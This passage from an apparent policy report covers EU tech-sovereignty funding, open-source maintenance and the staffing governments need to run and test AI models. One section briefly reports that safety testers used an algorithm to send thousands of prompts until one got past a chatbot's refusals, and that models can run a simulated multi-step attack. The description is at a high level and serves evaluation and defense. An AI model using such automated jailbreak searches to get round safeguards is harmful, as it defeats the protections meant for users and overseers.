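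The draft Cloud and AI Development Act, from the same package, would let the Commission buy cloud services on behalf of public bodies and would connect their open-source offices in a network (Open Future, *Beyond Open Source*, 2026). Joint buying could help a small ministry more than another training course would, because the ministry would get contract terms it lacks the size and lawyers to negotiate alone.

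The money is modest, at €2 billion over seven years. That is about €286 million a year, or roughly 0.1% of the €264 billion that the EU spends annually on IT. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) points out that the package's headline sums are mostly targets for money to be raised, with public funds meant to attract private investment. FSFE's *EU Tech Sovereignty* (2026), from a group that campaigns for free software, welcomes the strategy but objects that it is non-binding and lacks concrete milestones and secure funding.

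Gates, Givropoulou and Karhu (2026), in *How the EU's Tech Sovereignty Package Finally Puts Open Source to the Test*, also think €2 billion is too low for everything on the list. They work for OpenForum Europe, which had campaigned for such a fund and conservatively estimated its cost at €350 million. They also criticise the training plans, because the courses mostly teach people to use open source and few of the plans would produce people who can maintain a project. The existing programme for civil servants has already enrolled 44,000 people. A ministry would have the same problem if it trained thousands of officials to write prompts but none to read the logs.

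The strategy also leaves out shared resources other than code, such as public datasets. Open Future argues that this weakens Europe's plans for its own AI models, which need data as much as software. The gap affects a ministry that already runs a model more directly. The maintenance fund could pay for work on the software that serves the model, but a programme for maintaining code doesn't easily cover testing a new set of weights in Bulgarian or keeping a library of realistic benefit claims. The Digital Commons EDIC, a body through which several EU states jointly run digital projects, is already trying out maintenance funding with the Sovereign Tech Agency. It would be well placed to add shared test sets, if its members agreed to pay.

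### How much work AI tools can take over

AI already does some of the repetitive work. The New York Times reports that AISI's testers use an algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until one gets past its refusals, and that they broke through the safeguards of a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI can complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack much faster than a skilled human, who would need about 20 hours. An agency that lacks the staff for a security test could use such a model to run one on a copy of its own system.

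A second model can also reduce the staff time needed to mark answers. If it marks the 210,000 answers in the earlier testing example and people check only the 2% it rates most doubtful, the human work falls from 3,500 hours to 70. The team still has to check a random sample of the answers the second model passed, because it may have the same weaknesses as the assistant.

Repair has not sped up to match, and agencies have to test and install each fix. The UK is spending £70 million on a centre that will use AI tools to find weaknesses in important infrastructure, according to HM Treasury, and the owners of that infrastructure will need people to act on the results. People also have to notice when a result is wrong, as Japan's testers did with GLM-5.3. AI tools probably let a team of twelve test far more than it could by hand, but a ministry still needs skilled staff.

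### Does adoption build skill or spread it thin?

Advocates of self-hosting argue that governments lack skilled staff partly because they have bought so much as a service. Linåker and colleagues link outsourcing to weak software skills, which supports this view. An engineer who installs a model, watches it fail on real tax files and repairs the filter learns things that courses don't teach. The ministry also becomes a better customer, because its own staff can tell when a vendor is exaggerating. A state that waits until it has enough experts before running anything itself may never have enough.

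Critics reply that experts are scarce, so each new assistant takes a tester away from an older one, and that announcing an assistant is easier than maintaining it. Stanford FSI finds a significant gap between many countries' plans for sovereign AI and their ability to carry them out, with many efforts lacking clear funding and technical expertise. If forty projects competed for the same 92 people, most would have two each, and those two would spend their time keeping the servers running instead of testing.

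The critics are right that a government would struggle to sustain forty separate projects, but it can sustain one or two, as the advocates argue. People learn from running a system if they stay long enough to see it fail and have colleagues to ask. Two overworked engineers in a small ministry don't have those conditions. A government could start with one shared service and have each ministry send an official to the central team for six months before the ministry connects its own files. The official would return knowing how to test the assistant, and the central team would learn about the ministry's work, such as tax.
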